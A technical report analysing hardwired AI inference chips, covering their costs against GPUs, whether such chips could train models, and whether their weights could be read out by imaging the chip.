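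Low-precision weights are easier to build into a chip. The HC1 lost quality because Taalas compressed Llama 3.1, which Meta had trained at higher precision, to 3 and 6 bits. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format, so Liu and colleagues could build it in without compressing it further. Models trained to use only three weight values also do better than their precision suggests. Zhang and colleagues found that such models were worse at predicting text than full-precision versions but scored higher on the tasks tested, which the team attributes to less overfitting. A designer can therefore avoid most of the loss by choosing a model trained for low precision, although this leaves fewer models to choose from. The choice matters more than it would on a GPU, because an HC1 owner who gets poor answers can't load a more precise copy of the weights and can only add an adapter or wait for new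 chips.

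## What do hardwired chips cost, and when do they pay?

Building a model's weights into a chip moves most of the expense to before the first chip exists. Any chipmaker pays a fixed cost once, for the design and for photomasks, the patterned plates with which a factory prints each layer of a chip. Every further copy costs far less. Nvidia can spread a GPU's fixed cost over a very large number of copies, because buyers can all run different models on them. The fixed cost of a hardwired chip falls on the users of one model, and the maker has to recover it before they move on to a better one:

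cost per token = (fixed cost + number of systems × cost of each system) ÷ tokens those systems produce while people still want the model

### The fixed cost

Liu and colleagues have designed, but not built, a set of 16 chips that stores gpt-oss-120b in the chips' upper wiring. They estimate that a full set of photomasks for one 5-nanometre chip costs about $30 million, so 16 different sets would cost $480 million. Because the chips differ in only about 10 of their 70 layers, they can share most of the masks. This cuts the estimate to $64.6 million, made up of roughly $28 million for the shared masks and $2.3 million for each chip's own. The masks that carry the weights are also cheaper than the extreme ultraviolet masks needed for the finest layers, which cost five to eight times as much.

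Wafers, testing, packaging, licensed designs, software tools and outside services add $119.4 million, bringing the total to $184 million. A re-spin, a new version of the chips with different weights, would cost $44.3 million, most of it for masks. The factory could print the standard lower layers in advance and keep the partly finished wafers until new weights arrive.

That lower price applies only if the new model has the same shape as the old one, with the same number of layers and the same width. Liu and colleagues list changes of shape as future work. Until someone solves that, a successor with wider layers or more experts would mean starting almost from scratch.

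Their estimates for other models show how the fixed cost grows with size.

| Model | Weights | Estimated start-up cost | Cost per billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | $38 million | $4.8 million |
| QwQ | 32 billion | $69 million | $2.2 million |
| gpt-oss-120b | 120 billion | $184 million | $1.5 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | $353 million | $0.5 million |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | $462 million | $0.5 million |

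Hardwiring a larger model costs much less per weight, because more chips share the common masks. Larger models also cost more to run on GPUs, so hardwiring them can save more money.

All of these are desk estimates, and one has already changed a lot. In a January 2026 revision, Liu and colleagues lowered their estimate of the start-up cost for gpt-oss-120b to between $59.46 million and $123.5 million. The low end is less than the first version's estimate for photomasks alone.

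### Eight systems against 10,000 GPUs

In the first version, Liu and colleagues claim that their design delivers 8.6 times as many tokens per dollar as GPUs if the weights change every year, and 12.7 times as many if they never change.

Liu and colleagues compare the three-year cost of one rack of hardwired chips with that of a cluster of 10,000 H100s. The rack costs $186.2 million, nearly all of it fixed, or $274.8 million with two re-spins of the chips. The cluster costs $530.4 million, including $300 million for the GPUs and $45 million for electricity. The rack holds eight systems of 16 chips each, which together produce 2 million tokens per second in simulation. The GPUs produce 450,000, based on Liu and colleagues' figure of 45 per GPU. The rack therefore has 4.4 times the output at 35% to 52% of the cost.

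Elsewhere in the same version, Liu and colleagues say that they estimated the cost of a single system, although it would take eight to produce that output. The discrepancy matters little because the chips for seven more systems would add only $3.4 million, even at $30,000 a chip, the price they assume for an H100.

The GPU speed matters a great deal. A company that pays for its own GPUs has each one serve many people at once, and a single user can still receive more than 45 tokens per second. *Running gpt-oss-120b on H100*, a set of benchmarks from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that in tests of the same model between March and May 2026, each H100 handled 8,973 tokens per second while every user still received 50.

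That total includes both the tokens the GPU reads and those it writes. Each test request had a prompt of about 8,000 tokens and an answer of about 1,000, and SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* states that the firm calculates its costs over total tokens. Its prices are consistent with this. SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M2.5/M2.7 · Performance per Dollar* puts the cost of owning an H100 at $1.17 per hour for a large cloud company. At 8,973 tokens per second, that comes to $0.036 per million tokens, which matches the firm's figure for gpt-oss-120b. So each GPU wrote about 1,000 tokens per second and read about 8,000.

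In the hardwired design, prompt tokens and answer tokens pass through the same pipeline at the same rate, so a fair comparison counts both. Counting only the GPU's answer tokens strongly favors the hardwired chip, because it ignores eight ninths of the tokens the GPU processes. The table shows both comparisons, using Liu and colleagues' figure of about $53,000 to buy and run one H100 for three years.

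| H100 speed | H100s needed to match the rack | Their cost over three years | Hardwired rack's tokens per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 tokens per second, as in the original comparison | 44,400 | $2,360 million | 8.6 to 12.7 times better |
| 1,000, counting answers only | 2,000 | $106 million | 1.8 to 2.6 times worse |
| 8,973, counting prompts and answers | 223 | $12 million | 16 to 23 times worse |

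The real advantage in the first row comes from the slow GPU. Busy GPUs are cheaper at this scale on either count.

The hardwired rack would still use about a fifth as much electricity as the 223 GPUs. But electricity for those GPUs costs only about $1 million over three years, so saving most of it does little to repay $184 million. The rack may also run slower than estimated on requests this long. At full load, with 216 conversations of 9,000 tokens, each system would need about 143 GB of KV cache at 16 bits per number. Its chips have 5 GB of SRAM for the cache, so most of it would sit in the slower HBM.

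The January revision raises the claimed cost advantage to between 41.7 and 80.4 times. Liu and colleagues still say their design is 5,555 times as fast as an H100, which implies the same 45 tokens per second for the H100. If the cost comparison also uses that rate, correcting it makes the hardwired chip about 2 to 4 times better on cost when only the GPU's answers are counted, but 2.5 to 5 times worse when all the text the GPU processes is counted.

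### How many tokens it takes to break even

A simple way to find the break-even point is to ask how many tokens a GPU operator could produce for the price of the masks and design work:

break-even volume = fixed cost ÷ GPU cost per token

At $0.036 per million tokens, $184 million buys 5.1 quadrillion tokens. Spread over three years, that is 4.7 trillion a day, enough for 52 million people to each make ten 9,000-token requests daily. If only the tokens in the GPU's answers are counted, the cost is about $0.32 per million, and the same money buys a ninth as many.

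| Fixed cost to recover | Period | Daily tokens, counting prompts and answers | Daily tokens, counting answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| $184 million, the first estimate | 3 years | 4.7 trillion | 520 billion |
| $59.46 million, the lowest revised estimate | 3 years | 1.5 trillion | 170 billion |
| $44.3 million, one re-spin | 1 year | 3.4 trillion | 370 billion |

These volumes are minimums because they leave out the cost of building and running the hardwired systems. At full load, one system would replace about 28 H100s, which cost $860,000 to own for three years at SemiAnalysis' rate. Liu and colleagues allow about $280,000 per system for the server, the building and electricity, which leaves $580,000 to cover the 16 chips and the fixed cost. Even before paying for the chips, this raises the first figure in the table from 4.7 trillion tokens a day to about 7 trillion. Demand also falls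 at night, when the chips would have no other model to run.

Hardwired systems have a harder time competing on cost with GPUs newer than the H100. SemiAnalysis measured 5,280 tokens per second from an H100 and 42,816 from each GPU in Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack, with both serving each user at 113 tokens per second. Six of the newer GPUs match one hardwired system, and at $1.86 per hour each they cost about $290,000 over three years, almost the same as the $280,000 allowance for the hardwired system's server, building and electricity. On these numbers, the owner would save almost nothing per system even if the chips were free, and no volume would recover the fixed cost.

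GPUs are this cheap only at moderate speeds, though. If the simulation is right, the hardwired design would give each user more than 1,000 tokens per second at full load, and a GPU could match that only by serving very few people at once. The commercial case for hardwiring a model this size therefore depends on customers who will pay extra for speed. GPUs are the better choice for buyers who mainly want cheap tokens in bulk.

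### Taalas's much smaller bill

According to Bajic, Taalas brought the HC1 to market with 24 people and $30 million of the more than $200 million it had raised. That is close to Liu and colleagues' figure of $38 million for a model of the same size. The figures are not strictly comparable, because Taalas used an older 6-nanometre process and its spending included developing the method. But they suggest that a first chip for a small model costs tens of millions of dollars.

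The cost of the next model matters more, and Taalas may have a large advantage there. Only two of its chip's more than 100 layers change from one model to the next, according to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026). Taalas has not published the cost of those two layers, but Liu and colleagues' figures imply about $230,000 for each mask that carries weights. If Taalas pays a similar price and needs one mask per layer, the masks for a new model that fits on one chip would cost around half a million dollars.

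A company could recover the price of the new masks quickly. At the $0.05 per million tokens that Groq's cloud charges for Llama 3.1 8B, one HC1 generating 17,000 tokens per second nonstop would earn about $27,000 a year. Seventeen cards would bring in the price of the masks within a year, while recovering the original $30 million in the same time would take about 1,100. These estimates exclude the cost of making and running the cards and assume that customers keep every card busy.

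Taalas's advantage in mask costs should hold for bigger models if its second-generation chip, the HC2, also changes only two layers. A model with a trillion weights would fill about 50 HC2s, whose masks would cost around $23 million. The same model in Liu and colleagues' design would need about 133 chips with ten masks each, for about $307 million. The HC2's masks would cost less because Taalas expects to fit nearly three times as many weights on each chip and would change a fifth as many layers. Nobody outside the company has checked the HC2's we capacity or the number of layers it changes.

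### A model's life and a chip's schedule

A hardwired chip earns money only from the day it enters service until its customers stop using the model. Bajic says going from model to hardware takes two months, which is fast for a chip. This is possible partly because the factory can prepare in advance everything except the layers that hold the weights. But after two months a company has only its first working chips. It still has to make them in quantity, build servers around them and install them in data centres.

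Each month of delay shortens the time left to recover the cost. Suppose customers want a version of gpt-oss-120b for 12 months after its release, and the owner pays $44.3 million for a re-spin. To match the H100's price, the chips have to handle 4 trillion tokens a day if they enter service after two months, or 6.7 trillion if they enter service after six. A company that develops its own models could avoid most of this delay by freezing the weights and ordering the chips before release, but a chipmaker working from other companies' open models has to wait for the release.

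Meta released Llama 3.1 8B, the model built into the HC1, in July 2024, and Taalas unveiled the chip 19 months later. Bajic says the company chose the model because it was small and openly available, and concedes that it is "clearly not on the leading edge". Most of the delay came from developing the first chip, so it is a poor guide to how quickly Taalas could produce the second.

How long customers will want a model is much harder to estimate. Liu and colleagues assume that a production model lasts about three years, with new weights every year, and give GPT-4 as their example. The investment firm Activant Capital notes that gpt-oss-120b had been running on Cerebras's chips for about a year. Cerebras was still the most expensive company offering it, which Activant takes as a sign that its hardware is costly. If Cerebras could still sell a year-old model at the highest price on the market,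 some customers evidently valued speed more than having the latest model. But Cerebras took little risk in keeping the model, because it could load a different one onto the same wafers at any time.

### What AMD bought

AMD announced on 6 August 2026 that it had agreed to buy Taalas, without giving a price, and completed the purchase on 17 November. *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략* (박, 2026) cites AMD's quarterly report for a price of about $2.9 billion in cash and shares, of which up to $1.4 billion depends on certain conditions. Even the unconditional part, about $1.5 billion, is 50 times what Taalas spent on its first product.

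The price is decent evidence that AMD, a well-informed buyer, expects hardwired chips to be useful. It is weaker evidence that they pay for themselves today, since AMD was also buying people and methods. Futurum argues that the two-month design cycle was part of the attraction, at a time when AI agents are making it much cheaper to start a new chip design. AMD could apply that design cycle to chips without fixed weights. It also plans to sell Taalas's technology alongside its own GPUs, so it doesn't need hardwired chips to replace them.

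Taalas's products are still at an early stage. In February, Bajic expected a mid-sized reasoning model on the first-generation HC1 to reach the company's labs in spring, and a frontier model to be deployed on the HC2 in winter. As of early December 2026, the winter deadline has not passed. In August, SiliconANGLE still called the HC1 a test chip, and gave a target size for the HC2 but no measured speed. 박's account of the completed deal describes AMD's plans to fit the technology into its future accelerators but gives no release date. The best indication of how a large model might perform is still Taalas's own simulation of DeepSeek's R1.

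### Is any model stable enough?

The argument for hardwiring is that one good language model can do many jobs. Users change the task by changing the prompt, so the weights can stay fixed. Liu and colleagues add that leading companies usually serve only one or a few of their own models, and they expect competition to shift from what models can do to what they cost to run. Many tasks don't need the newest model. Groq's cloud was still selling Llama 3.1 8B two years after its release, presumably to customers who use it to sort messages or pull names out of documents. If a fixed model falls slightly short, an adapter may be enough to correct it, and a re-spin may be cheap, at least for Taalas.

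However, companies still compete on what their models can do. Cerebras has gone from running gpt-oss-120b to running OpenAI's much newer GPT-5.6 Sol on hardware that accepts any suitable weights. With hardwired chips, it would have needed a new set for each model and had to discard the old one. GPUs keep their value much better. In 2026, companies are using the 2022 H100 to serve models that did not exist when Nvidia designed it.

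GPU owners also benefit from better software. SemiAnalysis found that three software improvements together raised the output of DeepSeek's R1 on the B300 GPU from roughly 1,000 tokens per second to 14,000. The newest GPU racks can be 17 to 32 times as fast as the best H100 setup, depending on the number format. Better software could also speed up the programmable parts of a hardwired chip, such as those that handle the KV cache, but the owner can't switch to a more efficient model. A buyer of hardwired chips who breaks even against today's GPUs could therefore be losing money a year later, even if customers still like the model.

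Hardwiring tends to save the least on the models that stay in use longest. An 8-billion-weight model can keep its customers for years, but they already pay only a few cents per million tokens. Serving the largest models costs far more, so hardwiring one could save much more money, but developers also replace these models the soonest. The best candidate is probably a mid-sized model whose developer controls the release date, serves it to very many people and can charge for speed. OpenAI, for example, could plan its chips around its own releases. A small country that wants a model for its schools and clinics would have to share the fixed cost with others that want the same model.

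## Could any of these chips still be used for training?

Only hardwired chips make training impossible, and only for the weights built into the silicon. Programmable inference accelerators could train models if someone wrote the software and accepted the inefficiency. Whether architecture-fixed chips could do so depends on how much control software has over their circuits.

| Chip | Pre-training a model from scratch | Changing all the weights of a finished model | Training an adapter |
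|---|---|---|---|
| Programmable inference accelerator, such as the Groq 3 LPU | Possible, but takes many chips and new software | Possible | Possible |
| Architecture-fixed chip | Practical only if software can run the circuits one operation at a time | Possible, because the weights load from outside | Possible if the chip accepts adapters |
| Hardwired chip, such as the HC1 | Impossible, except perhaps for tiny models | Impossible | Possible, on the chip or elsewhere |

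### Programmable inference accelerators

The LPU already has the circuits that training needs. Its matrix units can do the multiplications of a backward pass. Its vector units can do the optimizer's update, since they handle arithmetic on individual numbers and convert between number formats, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX Everything We Know*. A compiler can also schedule training in advance, as the LPU's fixed timetable requires, because each step repeats the same operations on the same amount of data.

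Quantum computing work published by Nvidia in December 2026 shows how general the LPU is. A program called a decoder uses a stream of measurements to work out which errors a quantum computer has made, and it has about 10 microseconds to respond. Nvidia's engineers wrote two decoders for the LPU. Both use belief propagation, which passes probabilities back and forth between the measurements and the errors that could explain them until the estimates settle. According to the machine-written summary at the top of Nvidia's post, one was more than ten times as fast as a standard decoder on ordinary processors, and the other responded more than a hundred times as fast as a GPU.

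Neither decoder is a neural network, so the LPU is not restricted to the arithmetic of language models. But like text generation, the decoders suit the chip because they move small amounts of data very quickly. Several decoding jobs fit in one chip's 500 MB of SRAM. The decoders are good evidence that engineers could program an LPU to train models, but because training involves far more data, they are no evidence that it would do so efficiently.

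Memory is the main difficulty. For a model with eight billion weights, the weights, gradient and optimizer's records take 128 GB. That would fill the SRAM of all 256 LPUs in an LPX rack, leaving no room for activations, whereas one Rubin GPU could hold the same data with 160 GB to spare. A second rack would have room for the minimum activations of about 490,000 tokens. A cheaper arrangement would keep the high-precision copy of the weights and the optimizer's running averages, which training needs only once per step, in the 12 TB of ordinary memory that Nvidia puts in each rack. The working weights and gradient would then fit on 64 LPUs, leaving the other 192 for activations.

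The rack has plenty of computing power. StorageReview lists each LPU at 1.2 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second, so a rack has the peak speed of about 155 H100s. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. Training the smaller model on 15 trillion tokens, as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, would take one rack 27 days at full speed, or about 80 days at a third of that speed. At the same 16 bytes per weight, a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would fill the memory of 84 racks, or about 21,500 LPUs, while DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s. How wasteful this would be depends on the price of a rack, which is hard to establish, and on how much of the peak speed the software could use.

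Training an adapter would take much less memory. The frozen weights at 8 bits each and the adapter's training data come to about 8.3 GB. Two trays of 16 LPUs could hold that and the minimum activations for about 29,000 tokens.

Makers' statements about training mostly describe what they support. In 2024 Groq said that it "does not currently support ML training" on the LPU, but the same page offered customers fine-grained control of the processor and the option to program it by hand. A customer with enough skill could therefore try to write their own training software. Cerebras's wafers and Google's Ironwood can already both train and run models.

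### Architecture-fixed chips

A chip with circuits for only one kind of network might be unable to run the backward pass or accept new weights after every training step. The clearest test is Apple's Neural Engine, a unit in its phones and computers that runs finished models. It supports a fixed set of operations in 16-bit arithmetic. Its compiler builds the weights into each program, so changing the weights normally means recompiling the program.

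*Orion* (Kumaresan, 2026) describes training a transformer with 110 million weights on Apple's Neural Engine, using private Apple software that other programmers had reverse-engineered. The Neural Engine ran the forward pass and carried the error back through the layers, while the computer's main processor calculated the gradient for each weight and ran the optimizer. At first, recompiling the program took 4.2 seconds of every 5.1-second step. Kumaresan then found a way to unload the compiled program, replace its weight files on disk and load it again without recompiling. That took half a second and cut each step to 1.3 seconds, so 1,000 steps took 22 minutes.

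The training ran, but it did not produce a useful model. The loss fell only from 12.3 to about 9, and the model has about one seventieth as many weights as Llama 3.1 8B. With another small model, the main processor generated 283 tokens per second and the Neural Engine generated 170. The training results probably don't depend on one machine, because *Apple Neural Engine* (2026) reports a separate training run that reached the same final accuracy, to within 0.001, on different generations of the hardware.

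A chip with loadable weights may be able to run the backward pass without a separate reverse path. Software can store each weight matrix with its rows and columns swapped, as if it belonged to an ordinary layer, and the forward-pass circuits will do the multiplication. This works only if the software can run one layer's multiplication by itself and read the intermediate results, as it can on the Neural Engine. A chip that carries every token through the entire model in one fixed sequence might allow neither, which would make backpropagation impossible. The label "transformer chip" doesn't establish whether Etched's Sohu or Manohararajah and Thangarasa's design could run backpropagation, so an inspector would have to examine the circuits and the software.

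### Training without a backward pass

A chip that can't run a backward pass can still train a model by trial and error. The operator adds small random numbers to the weights, runs the model forward and checks whether its answers have improved.

MeZO, a method published by Malladi and colleagues in 2023, applies this idea to language models. It picks one random change to all the weights, measures the model's error with the change added and with it subtracted, and moves the weights in whichever direction gave the smaller error. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) says that MeZO greatly reduced the memory needed but fine-tuned models no better than existing methods.

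Evolution strategies, an older family of methods, test many random changes before each update:

new weights = old weights + α × (R₁ε₁ + R₂ε₂ + … + R_Nε_N) ÷ N

Here N is the number of altered copies of the model, εₙ is the random change to copy n, Rₙ is that copy's score, and α sets the size of the step. The scores average zero, so a copy that scored below average moves the weights away from its change.

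Suppose four copies change one weight by +1, −1, +0.5 and −0.5, and their scores are 1.4, −1.4, 0.2 and −0.2. Multiplying each change by its score gives 1.4, 1.4, 0.1 and 0.1, which average 0.75, so the weight goes up by 0.75 × α. The same calculation updates every other weight, using the same four scores.

Qiu and colleagues adjusted every weight of models with 0.5 billion to 8 billion weights this way, using only 30 altered copies per update. Their main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Llama 3.1 8B, the model in the HC1, went from solving 8.1% of puzzles to 61.2%. Reinforcement learning, the usual way to train a model on rewards for good answers, reached at most 51.3%, even though the team tuned its settings separately for each model. Countdown is a narrow test, but *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) extends the comparison to mathematics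 benchmarks.

This kind of training takes little more memory than running the model. Qiu and colleagues store only temporary data the size of one layer and the random seed for each change, so they can regenerate the change later. For Llama 3.1 8B at 16 bits, the model and this extra data take about 16.5 GB, or 33 LPUs, plus room for the KV cache. Backpropagation would take at least 128 GB.

In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) made the method much faster by giving each copy of the model a change structured like a LoRA adapter. All the copies can then share the main matrix multiplication, running at up to 91% of the speed of ordinary inference. In 12 hours on 32 GPUs, they raised a 14-billion-weight model's score on a 2024 American mathematics competition from 13% to 30%, though its score on a harder contest rose only from 11% to 13%. They could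 not run a standard reinforcement learning method in this test because its optimizer needed too much memory. A cap on memory can therefore prevent the usual kind of training while still allowing this one.

The method struggles to train models from scratch. Sarkar and colleagues pre-trained a tiny language model that used only 8-bit integers, with six layers and 256 numbers per layer. It predicted text slightly better than a transformer of similar dimensions trained by backpropagation on the same amount of data per step. But it needed more than a million altered copies of the model for each update and about 180 times as many GPU-hours as the transformer. That ratio could be better or worse for a large model. For now, forward-only methods are practical for improving a finished model, but building a new one with them takes a great deal of computation.

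An agreement that defined training chips as those that can run backpropagation would therefore be too narrow. It would cover nearly all practical pre-training but miss chips that could substantially improve a 14-billion-weight model overnight. A limit on interconnect would also miss this kind of training, because the copies of the model exchange only seeds and scores, a few bytes each. A better definition would specify which weights a user can change, and how many, by any method.

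### Hardwired chips

No training method can change the HC1's main weights, which are stored in mask ROM. The ROM has circuits that select and read a row of transistors, but none that write to it. Even if backpropagation or an evolution strategy found better weights, they could not be written to the ROM.

The adapter can change because it sits in SRAM. For each layer that has one, the chip computes

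output = XW + s × (XA)B

where X is the layer's input, W is the fixed weight matrix, A and B are the adapter's two small matrices, and s is a scaling factor. Bajic does not say where customers should train the HC1's adapters. Backpropagation on the chip would be difficult, because the error has to travel back through the fixed weights of every later layer to reach an adapter. The HC1 would need reverse circuits for that, and Taalas has not announced any.

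A customer can easily train the adapter on a single GPU instead, because Meta publishes the weights of Llama 3.1 8B. The adapter should work best if the customer trains it against the 3-bit and 6-bit weights that Taalas built into the chip, since an adapter fitted to the original model wouldn't correct for the compression. Taalas would have to supply those compressed weights.

The chip itself could also tune an adapter using only forward passes. *ESSA* (Korotyshova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) starts with a short round of ordinary fine-tuning to create an adapter. It then splits each of the adapter's matrices into fixed directions and a strength for each direction, and adjusts only the strengths, which leaves about 2,000 to 4,000 numbers to train. In each round, every GPU tries a different set of strengths on the same questions and returns a score. The method then shifts towards the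 sets that scored best.

The adapter raised a 7-billion-weight model's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems, from 72.3% to 86.7%. Reinforcement learning on all of the model's weights reached 87.0%. The adapter was much less effective at teaching a different model to follow detailed instructions, reaching 55.5%, compared with 69.2% when all the weights could change. The method also ran with weights stored in 4 bits and on a model with 72 billion weights.

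Korotyshova and colleagues ran their method on GPUs, so applying it to the HC1 is an extrapolation, but the chip appears to have everything the forward-only stage needs. In one of their mathematics tests, about 2,000 trial adapters were enough for strong progress. If each adapter were tested on 300 questions, with 500-token answers, the total would be 300 million tokens, which one HC1 could generate in about five hours.

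Korotyshova and colleagues state that their method cannot pre-train a model, and the first round of fine-tuning normally needs backpropagation on another machine. Sarkar and colleagues' method would also be much less powerful on a hardwired chip, because the sum of its many small changes would have to fit in the adapter. On a GPU, those changes add up to an unrestricted change in the full weight matrix.

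A user could try to ignore the built-in model and train a new one in the SRAM. Wang and colleagues' ROMA chip has 288 MB of SRAM for adapters and the KV cache. Even if software could use all of it for training, at 16 bytes per weight it would hold a model of 18 million weights, less than 1/400 the size of Llama 3.1 8B.

### What a sufficiently limited chip would need

In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart wrote that current inference chips "are not all sufficiently limited" to prove that their owner isn't training. Their examples of inference hardware were chips from Groq, Amazon and Etched. Later evidence supports their conclusion for programmable accelerators. They may have overestimated the limits of other chips when they suggested that an inflexible order of operations could be enough to prevent training, because a training step has a fixed order too.

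They also list inference-only chips among the measures that depend on today's approach to AI development, which centres on pre-training large transformers. Forward-only tuning is one way development could depart from that approach.

The first requirement for a sufficiently limited chip is weights that nobody can rewrite in the field. Mask ROM meets this requirement. Flash memory wears out with repeated rewriting, but this prevents only pre-training, which takes hundreds of thousands of steps. Flash typically survives thousands of rewrites, and Sarkar and colleagues tuned a 7-billion-weight model on school mathematics in 260 updates.

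The chip's general-purpose writable memory would also have to be too small to hold another useful model, but processing long documents takes a lot of writable memory. Llama 3.1 8B needs 17.2 GB of cache for a conversation of 128,000 tokens. At 16 bytes per weight, the same memory could hold the data needed during training for a model of about one billion weights. A designer could avoid this problem by building circuits that use the cache only to look back over earlier tokens, but an inspector would then have to verify those circuits.

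A supplier could leave out support for adapters, or make the chip accept only adapters that carry the supplier's cryptographic signature. Both options would stop a recipient from improving the model on its own, but the recipient could still use the model's answers as training data elsewhere. Either choice would also stop a health ministry from adapting the model to local medical terms without asking the supplier. A signature check would work only until someone broke it.

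## Can the weights be read out of a hardwired chip?

A recipient that can't retrain the model on a hardwired chip still has a physical copy of it. If its laboratories could photograph the wiring and work out the weights, it could get around the chip's limits by loading them onto GPUs and training the model further. Extracting the weights from the HC1 would be pointless, because anyone can download its model, Llama 3.1 8B, from Meta. The risk is to proprietary models, whose developers keep the weights secret.

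Taalas has so far worked with open models, but The Next Platform says it is easy to imagine OpenAI and Anthropic ordering custom chips for their proprietary ones. It also reports that Paresh Kharya, Taalas's vice president of products, estimates that training a model costs 100 times as much as a reasonable volume of chips customized for it. If he is right, the weights are worth far more than the chips that carry them.

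### Two ways to see inside a chip

Governments and companies already take chips apart to look for hidden changes, counterfeits and copied designs. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026) reviews 187 papers on the subject. In the usual method, a laboratory strips the chip down layer by layer and photographs each layer with a scanning electron microscope, which sweeps a beam of electrons across the surface and can resolve details of a few nanometres. Software then joins the images, picks out the wires and transistors, and traces how they connect. The electrons barely penetrate the material, so each layer must be removed to photograph the one below, which destroys the chip.

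X-rays pass through the chip, so researchers can image it without removing layers. The finest resolution reported is 4 nanometres, according to the Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record*. The institute, a Swiss research centre, used ptychography, in which a computer reconstructs the image from many overlapping X-ray patterns, without a lens to focus the rays. But the researchers first had to cut a sample less than 5 micrometres wide out of the chip. Collecting the data took 40 hours, which an upgraded X-ray source could in theory reduce to one, according to Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024). The HC1 would yield about 40 million pieces of that size, and imaging them at an hour each would take more than 4,500 years.

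A related method works on a flat chip without cutting it up. The Paul Scherrer Institute used it on a chip made in a 16-nanometre process and reached a resolution of 18.9 nanometres. The detailed scan covered a circle about 40 micrometres across and took two days. At that rate, scanning the HC1 would take about 3,500 years. Members of the same team are working on faster scans that exploit the regular layout of chips, but Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues (2025) concede in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* that such methods are still too slow for large-scale chip inspection.

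The best X-ray results also depend on a synchrotron, a particle accelerator the size of a large building. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) describes a system that fits in an ordinary laboratory, but its resolution of about 77 nanometres is too coarse for the wiring in a modern AI chip.

A recipient with hundreds of identical chips can destroy a few, so keeping a chip intact would matter only if the supplier counted the chips and demanded the broken ones back. Electron microscopy is therefore the more realistic threat.

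### Machine time

At 10 nanometres per pixel, an image of one layer of the 815-square-millimetre HC1 has 8.15 trillion pixels. *Multiple-Beam Scanning Electron Microscopy* (Eberle, Schalek and colleagues, 2015) gives the speed of a conventional single-beam microscope as 20 million pixels per second. Multi-beam microscopes scan many small areas at once. The German manufacturer ZEISS says its 91-beam model can image a square centimetre at 3.5 nanometres per pixel in about three hours. That is 8.2 trillion pixels, about as many as in one layer of the HC1 at 10 nanometres per pixel.

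Taalas changes only two metal layers for each model, so those two must contain everything that distinguishes one model's weights from another's. The table therefore gives the time for those two layers as well as for 100 layers, which is roughly the whole chip.

| Microscope | Pixels per second | One layer | Two layers | 100 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One beam | 20 million | 4.7 days | 9.4 days | 1.3 years |
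| 61 beams, 2015 | 260 million | 8.7 hours | 17 hours | 36 days |
| 91 beams, sold by ZEISS | 760 million | 3 hours | 6 hours | 12 days |
| 331 beams, 2019 | 2.8 billion | 48 minutes | 1.6 hours | 3.3 days |

The last row is based on a single picture in *A 331-Beam Scanning Electron Microscope* (Nickell and Zeidler, 2019), which shows a patch of a graphics processor about a quarter of a millimetre wide and took 0.6 seconds to capture. Imaging a full layer of the HC1 would take about 19,000 such pictures, and the table does not include the time to move the chip between them. The ZEISS figure is a better guide for large areas, although it comes from a company that advertises the microscope for reverse engineering.

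Ten nanometres per pixel may also be too coarse for a chip made in a 6-nanometre process. Halving the pixel size quadruples the number of pixels, so the 91-beam microscope would need 12 hours per layer. Even then, imaging the two layers that differ between models would take one day, and imaging all 100 would take about seven weeks.

The data is manageable too. At one byte per pixel, a layer takes up about 8 terabytes and 100 layers about 800. Harvard researchers used a ZEISS multi-beam microscope to image a cubic millimetre of human brain, producing 225 million images that took up 1,400 terabytes. A well-equipped laboratory could therefore photograph a whole hardwired chip in a few weeks, if it could prepare the layers.

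### From images to weights

Preparing the layers is harder than photographing them, because the laboratory has to remove each one evenly across the whole chip. Karadağ and colleagues describe how uneven removal leaves residue in some places and wears away the circuit in others, and how dust can hide details so that even a person can't make them out. Mistakes can't be undone, so perfect results require several copies of the same chip.

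The number of images needed is also far beyond ordinary practice. A layer usually takes up to 1,000 images, according to *CRESS* (Hepp, Ludwig and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a scoring system for attacks that rely on reverse engineering. With the 91-beam microscope, a layer of the HC1 would take more than four million. Software has to join the images and recognize what they show. *Overcoming Data Scarcity and Confidentiality in Hardware Assurance via Synthetic Generation* (2026) still describes accurate recognition as a challenge. Programs trained on one chip often fail on another because materials, shapes and image quality differ. Karadağ and colleagues expect that people will always have to correct some results by hand.

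With eight billion weights, even a very low error rate leaves a lot to correct. If the software read 99.99% of the weights correctly, which nobody has demonstrated on a chip of this kind, it would still misread 800,000. Fixing them at one minute each would take a person more than six years of full-time work. If the laboratory imaged three chips and took the majority reading for each weight, only about 240 errors would remain, provided the errors were independent. Errors caused by dust would mostly cancel out because dust falls in different places on each chip, but a mistake in the recognition software would recur on all three.

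Errors in reading weights probably matter less than errors in reading ordinary circuits. One false connection can stop a processor from working, whereas a language model still works with the small errors that come from storing its weights in 4 bits. Large random errors do more damage, but a recipient with GPUs could try to repair them with further training. The recipient could also compare its copy's answers with those of the working chips. Nobody has published a test of how many weights can be misread before a model stops working.

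The circuits in the weight area are also very regular. An analyst who takes apart an ordinary processor has to work out what thousands of different parts do, but a hardwired model repeats the same structure billions of times, so a laboratory that knows how one connection represents one weight can apply that rule everywhere. Taalas keeps its encoding secret, but the HC1 holds a compressed version of a model that anyone can download. A laboratory could work out the encoding by comparing the chip's wiring with the public weights, then use it to read a later chip that stores a secret model in the same way.

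No published work is known to have recovered a language model from a chip's wiring. The research that Karadağ and colleagues reviewed falls well short of that. Only four of the papers deal with chips made in processes of 22 nanometres or smaller, and most cover processes introduced between 1999 and 2010. Researchers often share too little for others to check their work. Karadağ and colleagues could reproduce the main results with only seven of the 30 published sets of tools and data.

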